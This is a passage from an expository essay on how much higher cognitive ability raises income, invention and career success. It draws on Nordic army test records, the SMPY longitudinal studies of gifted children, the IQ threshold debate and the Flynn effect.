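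The disagreement seems unresolved. The Finnish and Norwegian result has stronger support, since it appears in two countries that used different tests, the combined samples are about twelve times as large as the Swedish one, and top-coding would have worked against it in Finland. At the least, the Swedish plateau shouldn't be treated as a general fact about rich people.

### How able top earners are, and how much the ablest earn

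Even if the plateau is real, ability above a certain level could still be useful. Both curves show how able top earners are, but someone considering a doubled working memory wants to know how much the ablest people earn, and the answers to these two questions can be very different.

Suppose a country has 1,000 exceptionally able people and 50,000 moderately able ones. If 5% of the first group and 1% of the second reach the top, the top will have 50 exceptionally able people and 500 moderately able ones. People at the top will then look unexceptional on average, even though being exceptionally able makes a person five times as likely to get there.

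This is why the modest ability of top earners is weak support for the threshold hypothesis, the claim that above some level, often put at an IQ of 120 or 130, more ability adds little to achievement. Suppose there is no threshold at all, ability and earnings both follow normal curves, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The top 1% on a normal curve are on average 2.67 SDs above the mean. The top 1% of earners would then average

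0.3 × 2.67 ≈ 0.8 SD

above the mean in ability, or an IQ of 112. That is close to what all three countries found.

However, a straight-line relation can't produce a plateau. With the same correlation, men at the 90th percentile of earnings would average about 0.4 SD above the mean in ability, half the average for the top 1%. The curve flattens only if luck is more extreme than ability, so that a huge income more often reflects extreme luck.

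Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes models of this that Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu built in 2012. In one, simulated people with different levels of skill go through a series of trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. The most skilled people already succeed so often that the boost hardly helps them. Moderately skilled people who happen to start well can catch up, and there are many more of them, so they come to dominate the group with the most successes. When the boost is strong enough, that group has less skill on average than the group just below it. The most skilled people still do very well, but an outsider can't pick them out by looking at who succeeded.

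Terviö also examined earnings by test score in the Finnish data. Men's average rank in earnings rose in almost a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability, and slightly faster above that. Men in the top 1% of scores were among the top 1% of all wage earners in 11% of the years between ages 35 and 45. Some of that is because men of that age earn more than most workers. Still, there is no sign of a threshold within the range the test measured.

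Individuals varied widely around these averages. Among men at the 10th percentile of earnings, a quarter were at least nearly as able as a typical man at the 80th percentile. Ability varied less among top earners, with the middle half of men in the top 1% spanning about 0.9 SD, compared with about 1.5 SDs in the lower half of the earnings distribution. This fits the idea that low ability makes it hard to earn a great deal, but high ability doesn't protect people from earning very little.

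### Pay and wealth

How much a large gain in ability would help someone depends on how strongly ability is related to success. Tarmo Strenze's 2007 meta-analysis, *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, combined studies that tested people and followed them for years. After corrections, test scores correlated with education at 0.56, with occupational status at 0.43 and with income at only 0.20. Parents' social status and school grades predicted success about as well as test scores did. *Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market* describes earlier estimates of around 0.6 for education, which agree with Strenze's figure.

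The Swedish records suggest why the figure for income is so low. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, studied about 1.2 million men aged 30 to 56. Ability and year of birth together explained 5% of the variation in annual earnings, which implies a correlation of at most 0.22 between ability and annual earnings. For full-time monthly wages, they explained 18%, which implies a correlation of at most 0.43. Annual earnings also depend on hours worked, illness and job loss, which probably depend less on ability. Lindqvist and Vestman (2011), in *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, found that men who were unemployed or earned very little tended to lack the qualities that army psychologists looked for in interviews, such as emotional stability, more than they lacked cognitive ability.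 Cognitive ability predicted earnings above the median better than those qualities did.

Bastani and colleagues found that each extra SD of ability went with about 20% higher labour income. They put the difference at 60% for capital income (interest, dividends and profits on sales of assets), but their coefficient of 0.56 is on a logarithmic scale, so the exact figure is 75% (e^0.56 ≈ 1.75). Looking only at salaries would therefore underestimate how much richer cleverer people tend to get.

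Part of the gap in capital income comes from investing better. From 2005 to 2007, each extra SD of ability was associated with a return on shares about 0.8 percentage points higher, compared with an average return of 15.3%. Interest on bank deposits was also higher, by about 8% of the average, perhaps because some people left their savings in accounts that paid nothing. Abler men also saved more, but adjusting for savings reduced the slope relating capital income to ability by only about a fifth.

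Some of the difference in these comparisons must come from family background, so Bastani and colleagues compared brothers. The abler brother still earned more, but the slope relating ability to income was 22% lower for labour income and 42% lower for capital income than among unrelated men. Brothers grow up in the same home and share about half of the genes that vary between people, so comparing them removes much of the family's influence. But the abler brother may also differ in other ways, such as being healthier or harder working. On the other hand, errors in the test scores make the slope look too small, and this effect is larger in comparisons of brothers.

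Personality accounts for another part of the link between cognitive ability and income. When the researchers also adjusted for the psychologists' ratings and the men's height, the slope of labour income on cognitive ability fell by about a third. Men with higher cognitive ability tended to have better ratings (correlation 0.38). Doubling a person's working memory would not make them more emotionally stable or socially mature, so the lower slope is the better guide to how much their income would rise.

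The timing of the gain may matter even more. Among men with the same level and field of education, an extra SD of ability was associated with about 8% higher labour income instead of 20%, and among those who also had the same occupation, only 3%. Ability seems to raise income mainly by getting people through more schooling and into better jobs. A child whose working memory doubled at ten could benefit from both, while an accountant whose working memory doubled at 45 might see little change in pay unless they retrained.

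### Inventors, executives and politicians

Patent records are a better test of Shockley's models than earnings. In 2023, Philippe Aghion and colleagues matched Finnish patents to the army's test scores. Terviö reports that the share of men who were inventors rose steadily with ability. About 7% of men with the highest score on the matrix test were inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

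If the highest matrix score is about two SDs above average, a sevenfold difference means that the chance of being an inventor rises about 2.6-fold with each SD, because 2.6 × 2.6 is close to seven. This is far more than the 27% rise in the hurdle model when ability improves performance on one hurdle, and far less than the fivefold or greater rise in the combination model with four ideas. The hurdle model would match it if ability raised performance by 27% on four of the eight hurdles, since 1.27⁴ is also about 2.6.

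The comparison is rough because the Finnish army tested reasoning, not working memory, and the figure counts how many men invented anything, not how much each of them invented. Clever men are also more likely to study engineering and to get jobs in which companies file patents. But the relation is steep and does not level off at high scores, although 93% of the highest scorers were not inventors. This relation is probably the best evidence in these records that more ability would lead to more discoveries.

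The records for executives look more like those for top earners. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer used test results for more than a million Swedish men. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% of the population in cognitive ability, about one SD above average. He was in the top 5% when cognitive ability, the psychologists' ratings and height were combined. For every large-company chief executive, more than a hundred other male managers had a better combination of the three.

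High ability is common among people who run large companies, but it is far from enough to get someone the job. The main constraint is the number of jobs. If a hundred qualified managers compete for one post, 99 will not get it, however able they are. A manager with a doubled working memory might stand out among the hundred if the board could recognise the difference and valued it more than experience or trust.

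In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and colleagues studied everyone in Swedish municipal and national politics and found that politicians had higher cognitive scores and better leadership ratings than the people they represented. The difference remained when they compared people from the same family, so it wasn't just a result of politicians coming from privileged homes.

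Positions of power are even scarcer than highly paid jobs. Sweden's parliament has 349 seats for an electorate of nearly eight million. Even if greater ability made an average person ten times as likely to hold a seat, their chance would be only about 1 in 2,200. A seat also gives its holder only a small share of power in a democracy, because each member has one vote regardless of IQ. These studies provide little evidence about power outside democratic institutions, such as the influence of someone who founds or seizes control of a movement.

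### Rosen's superstars

In Linköping University's figures, the top 1% of Swedish earners are no abler than the men just below them, yet they earn twice as much. Luck is one possible explanation. The economist Sherwin Rosen offered another in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), which showed how a small difference in talent can lead to a very large difference in pay.

His model depends on two conditions. First, people must prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones. A patient who needs heart surgery can't make up for a poor surgeon by having two operations. Second, the best performer must be able to serve many customers at little extra cost, as with recordings or software.

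Suppose one of two mathematics teachers is slightly better than the other. If each can teach only ten pupils, the better teacher fills her places first and can charge a little more, so she earns a little more. Now suppose both teach through online courses that cost €20, and a million pupils want one. If every pupil can tell which course is better, the better teacher earns €20 million and the other earns nothing, although their abilities haven't changed. In Rosen's model, income is the price times the number of customers. Both rise with talent, so income rises faster than talent does.

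High stakes have a similar effect without mass reproduction. A lawyer who wins 51% of difficult cases instead of 50% is worth an extra €100 to a client with €10,000 at stake, and an extra €1 million to a company with €100 million at stake. The best lawyers therefore tend to get the largest cases, and their fees reflect the size of the case as much as the difference in skill.

In markets like these, a person with a doubled working memory could gain far more than the average slopes suggest, because the best performer earns much more than the second best. But talent in Rosen's model means whatever customers pay for, which may be close to reasoning ability in software but have little to do with it in music or sales. The person would also have to find a market where they could be the best, and many of the people already in these markets have decades of practice.

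Much of a superstar's pay comes from ranking above competitors. If one of two courses is 2% better and replaces the other, pupils get a course that is 2% better, while its creator gets the whole market. Enormous pay is therefore a poor measure of how much a superstar has contributed or how much abler they are than their competitors.

### The chance of reaching the top 1%

A simple calculation shows how a huge gain in ability and a modest correlation combine. Take a person of average ability and raise them by 4 SDs, to an IQ of 160. This is a generous stand-in for doubling working memory, which the earlier estimates put at an IQ of between 122 and 150. Suppose success, whether in pay or in some other ranking, follows a normal curve and depends on ability and everything else like this:

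success = r × ability + √(1 − r²) × everything else

Here r is the correlation between ability and success, and all the quantities are in SDs. "Everything else" includes family, personality, health, effort and luck, and it stays the same when ability rises. The top 1% begins 2.33 SDs above the average. With a correlation of 0.3, a person of average ability gets there only if everything else is at least

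2.33 / 0.954 ≈ 2.44 SDs

above average, which is true of about 0.7% of people. After the gain, ability contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 SDs, so everything else has to be only

(2.33 − 1.2) / 0.954 ≈ 1.18 SDs

above average, which is true of about 12%. If only half of the correlation is causal, the right figure for r is 0.15, and the chance rises from 0.9% to 4%. The same method works for other goals:

| Goal | Correlation 0.3: before | After | Correlation 0.15: before | After |
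|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 9% | 47% | 10% | 25% |
| Top 1% | 0.7% | 12% | 0.9% | 4% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.06% | 2.4% | 0.09% | 0.6% |

The correlation of 0.3 lies between the Swedish figures for annual earnings and monthly wages, and above Strenze's 0.20 for income. Probably not all of it is causal, given how much the slopes fell when Bastani and colleagues compared brothers or took personality into account. The calculation also assumes a straight line. The true chances are higher if the relation steepens at the top, as in Finland and Norway, and lower if ability stops helping beyond some point. The data can't rule out the latter for an IQ of 160, because only about 1 person in 32,000 is 4 SDs above average. That would be about 11 of the 350,000 men in each of those countries, and the nine-point scale gives them the same score as thousands of others.

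Smaller gains have smaller effects. If the correlation is 0.3 and fully causal, a person with an IQ of 150 has about an 8% chance of reaching the top 1%, and a person with an IQ of 122 has about a 2% chance.

Whether a rise from 0.7% to 12% in the chance of reaching the top 1% is large depends on the purpose. It is a sixteenfold increase, and few other changes to a single trait could raise the chance as much. If 10,000 average people gained 4 SDs, about 1,200 of them would end up in the top 1% instead of about 70. The typical person among them would rise from the middle of the ranking to about the 88th percentile. The same gain would roughly double a person's pay at Bastani's slope for labour income, or raise it by about 75% at the slope for brothers.

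But seven out of eight of these people would still miss the top 1%, despite being abler than almost anyone they were likely to meet. Their 4 SDs would help them as much as being 1.26 SDs above average in everything else combined, and about one person in ten is at least that far above average. On these assumptions, an employer would have no reason to expect more success from someone with an IQ of 160 who is otherwise average than from someone of average ability with that advantage in everything else.

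The calculation also covers only a gain that others don't share, since a ranking can't show whether everyone has become richer.

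## Long-term studies of exceptionally able children

The Nordic armies' scores did not separate very able men from exceptionally able ones. Finding out whether that difference matters requires a harder test and several decades of follow-up, and a few American psychologists have done studies with both. The children they followed were naturally very able and did not have enlarged working memories, but the ablest were roughly as rare as people with a doubled working memory might be.

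Lewis Terman started the best-known of these studies in 1921. He picked 1,528 children from about the top 1% in IQ, with a cutoff just below 140 (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001, *Top 1 in 10,000*). By ordinary standards they did well. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) reports that 27% of the men and 4% of the women earned doctorates, at a time when few careers were open to women. But the group produced only a few esteemed scientists, which disappointed Terman. *How to raise a genius* (Clynes, 2016) recounts that two boys he had turned down, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, went on to win Nobel Prizes in physics. Shockley, whose models of research output came up earlier, had an IQ of 129, which was below Terman's cutoff.

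Many people concluded that a very high IQ is not much use, as the threshold hypothesis holds. Clynes credits Anders Ericsson and the writer Malcolm Gladwell with popularising a version in which, above the threshold, practice matters much more than ability. In *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, Stewart-Williams calls the idea "well known and well loved" but thinks it is false.

Terman's results hardly support it. Suppose one American in a million wins a Nobel Prize in science. Even if every winner came from the top 1% in IQ, only one in 10,000 of them would win, so 1,528 children would produce an average of 0.15 winners. It is also not very surprising that Terman rejected boys who later won. About four times as many children have IQs between 125 and 135 as above 135, so some future winners were likely to score too low for the study. An IQ of 129 is still in about the top 3%.

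### A university entrance exam at twelve

The psychologist Julian Stanley suspected that Terman would have found Shockley and Alvarez if he had used a test of mathematical reasoning. In 1968 Stanley met a bored 12-year-old who was teaching programming to graduate students, and gave him the SAT, the American university entrance exam for 16- to 18-year-olds. The boy scored well above what Johns Hopkins University required. Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) there in 1971, and the next year gave the maths part of the exam to 450 bright children aged 12 to 14. According to Clynes, many solved kinds of problems they had never seen in class.

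A test written for 12-year-olds can't separate very able 12-year-olds, because they all get nearly everything right. The SAT is hard enough to spread them out. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report in *Intellectual Precocity* that, for children under 13 at the time, a maths score of 500 out of 800 marked the top 1 in 200, and 700 marked the top 1 in 10,000. They estimate that more than a third of the range of human ability lies within the top 1%.

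Lubinski and Benbow, who took over the study from Stanley, think earlier researchers saw a threshold because their studies could not have detected any effect of ability above it. If everyone in the top 1% has almost the same test score, the scores can't predict which of them will get a patent, however much ability matters. A good test of the threshold hypothesis also needs a large sample, outcomes rare enough that most able people don't achieve them, and enough years for careers to develop.

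### Comparing quarters of the top 1%

*Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) tested whether ability stops mattering at an IQ of 130 by looking for differences in achievement within the top 1%. The sample was 1,243 boys and 732 girls from SMPY. By age 33, those who had been in the top quarter of the group in maths at 13 had significantly more doctorates in maths and science, more patents and more tenured posts at leading universities than those in the bottom quarter. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Kimberley Ferriman Robertson and colleagues, 2010) reviewed this and related work and rejected the idea that ability stops mattering above a threshold.

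A later analysis ranked more than 2,300 participants by their combined maths and verbal scores and looked at what they had achieved at least 25 years later. RIOT IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence* gives odds ratios comparing the top quarter with the bottom quarter of 3.56 for doctorates, 3.01 for patents, 2.31 for an income in the top 5% of Americans, and 4.55 to 4.97 for scholarly or literary publications. The site describes these figures as how many "times more likely" the top quarter were to succeed, but an odds ratio compares odds, which are the chance of an event happening divided by the chance of it not happening.

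The ratio of two groups' odds is close to the ratio of their chances when an outcome is rare, but the two differ more when it is common. In the top quarter, 13.2% of people had a patent, compared with 4.8% in the bottom quarter, so the odds were 3.0 times as high and the chance 2.75 times as high. If 20% of the bottom quarter had doctorates, an odds ratio of 3.56 would mean that 47% of the top quarter did, which is less than two and a half times as many.

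These results are hard to square with an IQ threshold at 120 or 130, since everyone in the comparison was above it, having scored in the top 1% for reasoning at 13. But a high ratio between groups can mean little for one person. About 87% of the top quarter had no patent, and only 10.5% had an income in the top 5%, compared with 4.8% of the bottom quarter, which is about what one would expect from Americans picked at random. The comparison with Americans in general is a little harsh, because the participants were in their mid-30s and many Americans reach their highest pay later.

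### Up to the top 1 in 10,000

The longest follow-up covers 1,650 people whom Stanley's team found in the 1970s, all in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell surveyed them at around 50 for *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014). Together, the participants had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles and obtained 681 patents. The typical man or woman among them earned about three times the national median for their age and sex. The participants had also received $358 million in research grants. Andrew Gelman (2015), a statistician who joined the study at 11, pointed out on his blog that these grants were a cost to taxpayers.

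Most members of the group were less extraordinary than the totals suggest. About three quarters had never published a refereed article, and 92% had no patent. Tenured professors at major research universities made up 4.1% of the group, top executives at well-known companies 2.3%, and lawyers at major firms or organisations 2.4%, so more than 90% held none of these three kinds of position.

Two other studies followed children whose ability was much rarer than that of the 2014 group. Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, followed 320 SMPY participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in either maths or verbal reasoning before age 13. Makel et al. (2016), in *When lightning strikes twice*, followed 259 equally able children from a talent search at Duke University to see whether SMPY's results held elsewhere. The table compares both groups with the 2014 group.

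| | General population | Top 1% in maths, at about 50 | Top 1 in 10,000 (SMPY), by 38 | Top 1 in 10,000 (Duke), by 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 2% | 33% | 44% | 37% |
| Patent | 1% | 8% | 15% | 9% |
| Refereed publication | under 1% in science | 25% | 24% | 39% |
| Published book | 0.9% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| Tenure at a major research university | well under 1% | 4.1% | 7.5% | 4.3% |

All three groups are far ahead of the general population, though the size of the gap depends partly on the figure used for the population. In 2006, Lubinski and colleagues took the normal rate of earning a doctorate to be 1% and wrote that members of the top group earned doctorates at 50 times that rate. Kell and colleagues put the normal rate at 2%, so the 44% of their group who earned doctorates is 22 times the normal rate.

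Comparing the top 1 in 10,000 with the top 1% is a more useful test of the threshold hypothesis, and the differences are less impressive. The SMPY group had clearly more doctorates and patents. The Duke group was far ahead only in publications, and its other figures are within sampling error of the top 1%. Age explains some of this, because the top 1% had about an extra decade to file patents and get tenure. The top 1% were also chosen for maths, and people who are strongest in verbal reasoning seldom file patents. Extra ability still seems to help at this level, but a hundredfold increase in rarity made a much smaller difference than the jump from the general population to the top 1%.

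The patent figures are close to the earlier estimate that, with a correlation of 0.3, a person who gains 4 SDs of ability has about a 12% chance of reaching the top 1%. On a normal curve, the top 1 in 10,000 are on average about 4 SDs above the mean. Roughly 1% of American adults hold a patent, compared with 9% of the Duke group and 15% of the SMPY group. So a straight line with a modest correlation fits fairly well even at this extreme, with no sign that the advantage levels off or suddenly increases. But these figures describe people who were born able and grew up that way, and the effect of raising someone's ability could well be smaller.

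Success within the SMPY group was also very uneven. One person accounted for 500 of its 872 musical productions. Seven people received 77% of the grant money, and one of them received $9 million. Of the 225 who reported an income at 33, half earned $80,000 or less, while one earned $1.4 million. They had all passed the same extreme cutoff, so their scores at 12 probably don't explain most of the differences between them.

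### Volunteers, schools and families

The children in these studies differed from other children in more than ability. They had done well on school tests, been invited to sit a university exam and accepted, which requires an attentive school and a supportive family. Clynes notes that programmes for gifted children in the United States have mostly benefited those who are also well off. Some participants also dropped out of contact. About 72% answered the 2014 survey, and if none of the other 28% had a patent, the true share of patent holders would be about 6% instead of 8%. These problems exaggerate the group's advantage over the general population. They matter less for comparisons between quarters of the top 1%, because all four quarters went through the same selection.

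Famous alumni are even weaker evidence. The mathematician Terence Tao, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, Sergey Brin of Google and Lady Gaga all passed through the Johns Hopkins centre for talented children. But by 2006 more than 200,000 children a year were taking part in American talent searches, so a few would have become famous even if the tests had measured nothing useful.

The children also got help because of their scores. In the top SMPY group, 95% had some form of faster schooling, about half skipped a grade and 19% entered university early. Clynes describes a comparison in which children who had skipped a grade were 60% more likely to earn a doctorate or a patent than similarly able children who hadn't, and more than twice as likely to get a doctorate in science or engineering. But the children weren't chosen at random to skip grades, and the keenest were probably more likely to do it.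 If skipping a grade does help, then part of the benefit of a high score comes from adults noticing it and changing the child's schooling, and someone whose working memory doubled at 30 would miss that part.

Family background is harder to rule out. Lubinski and Benbow report that among people with the same level of degree from universities of similar quality, the abler ones still achieved more. That comparison controls for some of the advantages a privileged family can buy, but not for ambition or contacts. In the 2006 study, 30% of the top group had at least one parent born abroad, compared with 41% of its most successful members (those who earned at least $100,000, had a medical degree or were on the tenure track at a leading university). So families seem to have made a difference even among children who had all met the same very high cutoff. Perhaps immigrant parents pushed harder, or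 passed on something the SAT doesn't measure.

### What the able wanted to do

Interests had a large effect on what people achieved. In 2006 Lubinski and colleagues compared 380 people whose score on a single childhood test had put them in the top 1 in 10,000 with 586 people who had been graduate students at America's best programmes in maths, engineering and physical science. The graduate students had earned their places through years of work in science. By their mid-30s, the two groups were equally likely to be in tenure-track posts at a top-50 university. The high scorers more often had very high incomes. The former graduate students were more likely to have patents, even when compared only with high scorers who had qualified in maths (26.6% against 19.0%).

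So a test at 12 could identify future professors about as well as admission to an elite doctoral programme. But wanting to be a scientist and training as one was linked to more success at inventing than an exceptional childhood score was. Lubinski and Benbow describe a 2019 study that found a similar pattern. By age 50, 12% of 677 precocious children had become eminent in their careers, compared with 20% of 605 elite graduate students in science. A related follow-up found that the students who became leaders in science had been more interested in the subject, less interested in other things, and had spent more time on their work.

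The pattern of someone's abilities also affects the kind of work they go on to do. Stanley's team gave 563 of the children tests of spatial ability, such as matching objects seen from different angles. By age 48, 160 of them had a patent or a refereed publication. Maths and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variation in the kind of creative work these 160 had done, and spatial ability explained another 7.5%. Those with patents tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal reasoning, while writers in the humanities tended to be stronger in verbal reasoning. If a larger working memory improved all of someone's abilities equally, it might raise how much they achieved without steering them toward a particular kind of work.

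Many participants didn't want the kind of career these studies measure. In the 2014 survey, 7% of the men and 30% of the women said they would not work 40 hours a week even in their ideal job. When asked what made their lives worth living, at least 60% of each sex mentioned family, and no more than 20% mentioned work. Someone with a doubled working memory might also choose not to pursue such a career, and a researcher counting patents would then record no effect.

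### Reasoning scores and working memory

None of these studies selected children for working memory. The SAT measures mathematical and verbal reasoning, including some things a child has learned. The closest evidence on working memory is a hard matrix test of fluid intelligence that 108 members of the top SMPY group took at about age 13. They averaged 29.0, about 1.2 SDs above a sample of undergraduates, who had averaged 21.7 with an SD of 5.9. Because fluid intelligence and working memory are closely related, these children probably had large working memories too, but nobody knows how large.

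Lubinski and colleagues estimated in 2001 that these children's IQs averaged 186, but an average of about 160 fits better with how they were selected. The researchers had chosen the children at a rate of 1 in 10,000, while only about 1 person in 26 million would score 186 or higher on a normal curve with the scale's SD of 16. The estimate was too high because it measured each child's lead in SDs of other talent-search children, who were already a select group and so varied less than children in general. This made each extra point count for too much.

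The 2014 group, drawn from the top 1%, is a better guide to the effects of a doubled working memory than the top 1 in 10,000. By one earlier calculation, about 1 in 10,000 people would have a working memory that large, but they would not usually be that exceptional in reasoning. The earlier estimates of their expected IQ ranged from 122 to 150, and the top 1% average about 140. A third of the 2014 group had doctorates and 8% had patents, but those figures would be too high for people at the lower end of that IQ range.

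### Ordinary people and early stars

Studies of whole populations avoid the problem of relying on volunteers. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (2021), Brown, Wai and Chabris combined four representative studies that had followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, the earliest from 1957, to test whether ability stops helping, or starts to hurt, above an IQ of 100 or 120. For most outcomes in education, work, health and social life, people with more ability in youth had better results, and the relation was either close to a straight line or practically absent. Almost none of the departures from a straight line were large enough to matter.

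This is the best evidence against a threshold at 120, because thousands of people in such a sample are above that level. But a representative sample of 48,558 would contain only about 490 people from the top 1% and about five from the top 1 in 10,000, so a change in slope at an IQ of 150 could easily go unnoticed. The slope was also shallow for many outcomes. Ability explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation, equivalent to correlations of about 0.04 to 0.51.

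A review in *Science* seems at first to contradict the studies of gifted children. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) combined research on top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players, with data on 34,839 world-class adults. They found that exceptional young performers and world-class adults are largely different people, a finding the coaching organisation Sport for Life headlined *90% of Elite Youth Performers Never Become Elite Adults*. The world-class adults had improved more slowly and practised a wider range of things when young than the young stars, who had typically improved fast by concentrating on one activity.

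Exceptionally able children can have an enormous advantage even if 90% of them never reach the top as adults. Suppose a million children play chess, 100 of them are young stars, and 100 of the million later become world-class adults. If ten people are in both groups, 90% of the young stars never become world-class, and 90% of the world-class adults were never young stars. Yet a young star's chance of becoming world-class is 1 in 10, while everyone else's is about 1 in 11,000. Similarly, top earners can look unexceptional in ability even if exceptional ability greatly improves a person's chance of becoming one.

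The review also concerns early performance, which is not the same as ability. A ten-year-old can lead the national rankings because of an early start, a good coach or a birthday that makes them the oldest in their year, and rivals can later overcome these advantages. A larger working memory would presumably last. It might also encourage the narrow specialisation that Güllich and colleagues found in young stars, if adults urged a child who learned one thing very quickly to do nothing else.

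## What happened when whole populations gained cognitive ability

Part of the gifted children's success came from being more able than most of their competitors, and that part would have vanished if everyone else had been equally able. Their careers are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a whole population becomes more able.

### Ten candidates for one post

Suppose ten equally able scientists are competing for an academic chair that pays an extra €100,000 a year. Each one's chance of getting it is their ability divided by the total ability of all ten. Each also makes useful discoveries in proportion to their ability, starting at one a year. One of them, Anna, doubles her ability, and later the other nine do the same.

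| | Nobody improves | Only Anna improves | All ten improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's chance of the chair | 10% | 18.2% | 10% |
| Each rival's chance | 10% | 9.1% | 10% |
| Anna's expected extra pay | €10,000 | €18,200 | €10,000 |
| Extra pay for the whole group | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Discoveries a year by the whole group | 10 | 11 | 20 |

When Anna alone improves, she gains about €8,200 in expected pay, and her nine rivals lose about €900 each. If all ten improved, the group's total pay would not rise, so multiplying Anna's gain by ten would overestimate the group's gain in pay by about €82,000. Looking only at pay would also miss the ten extra discoveries, since nobody in this example pays for them.

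When a person's pay rises, the increase is larger than the gain to society if pay depends on beating other people, and smaller if much of the value of the work goes to others.

### Three points a decade

Whole populations have made large gains in cognitive ability, at least as measured by intelligence tests. Through most of the twentieth century, each generation scored higher than the one before. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* puts the American gain at three IQ points a decade for about a century, and the gain in some other countries at seven or eight. Few people notice the rise, because test makers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test.

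A gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to 30 points over a century. By the earlier estimates, a person with doubled working memory would have an expected IQ between 122 and 150, a gain of 22 to 50 points. The average American's test score has therefore already risen about as much as a doubling might raise it.

IQ scores must have risen by more than everyday competence did. By today's norms, the average American of a century ago would have an IQ of about 70, around the level at which psychologists consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability, yet people of that time ran farms, railways and governments.

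Test scores may have risen partly because the questions became easier for later generations. Suppose a child in 1930 had never seen a puzzle with a missing piece in a grid of shapes, while a child in 1990 had done dozens in activity books. The second child would solve more of them even if the two reasoned equally well. Researchers check for this by testing whether people of equal ability do equally well on a question in different years, a property known as measurement invariance. *Executive Function Flynn Effects Are Independent of Psychometric g in Aging Populations* (Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig, 2026) notes that without it, an apparent change in ability can be the wrong size or even go in the wrong direction. Older tests often lack the records needed to check. Later generations may also try harder, or be quicker to guess when they don't know.

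The gains also tend to be larger on tests of fluid intelligence than on tests of learned knowledge such as vocabulary. As *To g or Not to g?* describes, some researchers call the Flynn effect "hollow" because of this unevenness, arguing that people have become better at certain tests without a rise in the general ability behind them all. Others reply that better living conditions let people specialise, which would make the gains uneven. The second group may be right that something real improved, but the unevenness still makes it unsafe to treat a 30-point Flynn effect like a 30-point difference between two people today.

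### Memory spans hardly moved

If the rise in reasoning scores came from larger working memories, memory spans should have risen too. *The Flynn effect for verbal and visuospatial short-term and working memory* (Wongupparaj et al., 2017) combined 1,754 samples with 139,677 people over 43 years. It covered digit span, in which people repeat a list of digits, and the Corsi test, in which they tap blocks in the same order as an experimenter. Both tests also have a backward version, in which people reverse the order. Psychologists often treat backward span as the better measure of working memory, because reversing a list requires people to work on what they are storing, while repeating it forwards mainly requires storage.

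Forward spans rose over time, while backward spans fell. The correlation between a study's year of publication and its participants' average score was 0.12 for forward digit span and 0.10 for the forward Corsi test, against −0.06 and −0.17 for the backward versions. These correlations show the direction of each trend but not how much spans changed. Even for the backward Corsi test, which had the strongest correlation, year of publication accounts for only about 3% of the variation between samples.

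The declines may not be real. *Datasets for forward/backward digit span and Corsi-block tests* (Wongupparaj, 2020) lists 594 samples for backward digit span and 111 for the backward Corsi test. If each sample counted equally, the rise in forward digit span would be the only statistically significant change among the two rises and two declines. Wongupparaj and colleagues report all four as significant, probably because they gave larger samples more weight. Robin Morris, one of the researchers, called the decline "not huge" in King's College London's *Aspects of intelligence may be declining*.

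Andrzejewski and colleagues found a different trend on another memory test when they compared 128,610 people over 50 in 22 European countries between 2005 and 2022. Immediate recall of a ten-word list, which they count as working memory, rose by 0.38 SD, but the gain shrank substantially after they adjusted for age and education. Long-term memory may have helped, because ten words are far more than the four chunks usually attributed to working memory and people could recall them in any order. *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* combined 287 samples from 32 countries and found that concentration scores rose moderately among adults from 1990 to 2021, but not among children.

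None of this suggests that working memory grew nearly as much as reasoning scores did. Either much of the gain in scores didn't reflect better reasoning, or people learned to reason better with the working memory they already had. In both cases, the Flynn effect is a poor substitute for an experiment that doubled everyone's working memory. But it does show that a population's reasoning scores can rise a lot while its working memory stays about the same.

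### What higher scores were worth in Finland

The army records used for the Finnish earnings curve also show test scores rising. Jokela, Pekkarinen and colleagues (2017), in *Secular rise in economically valuable personality traits*, used the scores of 419,523 men, about 79% of all Finnish men born between 1962 and 1976. The test questions stayed the same throughout. Between men born in 1962 and those born in 1976, average scores rose by 0.55 SD on the matrix test, 0.40 SD on arithmetic and 0.21 SD on verbal reasoning.

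The researchers estimated the value of this by measuring how men's earnings at ages 30 to 34 varied with their cognitive scores, then applying the same relation to every birth year. Predicted earnings were about €2,200 a year (10%) higher for men born in 1976 than for those born in 1962. Personality scores also rose, and when the researchers accounted for both, the rise in predicted earnings due to cognitive ability was 8%.

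The 10% increase was predicted, not measured. The prediction comes largely from comparing men with each other, and abler men may earn more partly because they get jobs ahead of less able men. If so, the prediction is too high for a whole generation, for the same reason that the economist was wrong to multiply Anna's gain by ten. But it could be too low if abler workers also make their colleagues more productive. Comparing the two groups' actual earnings wouldn't settle this, because the oldest men turned 30 in 1992, during a severe depression in Finland.

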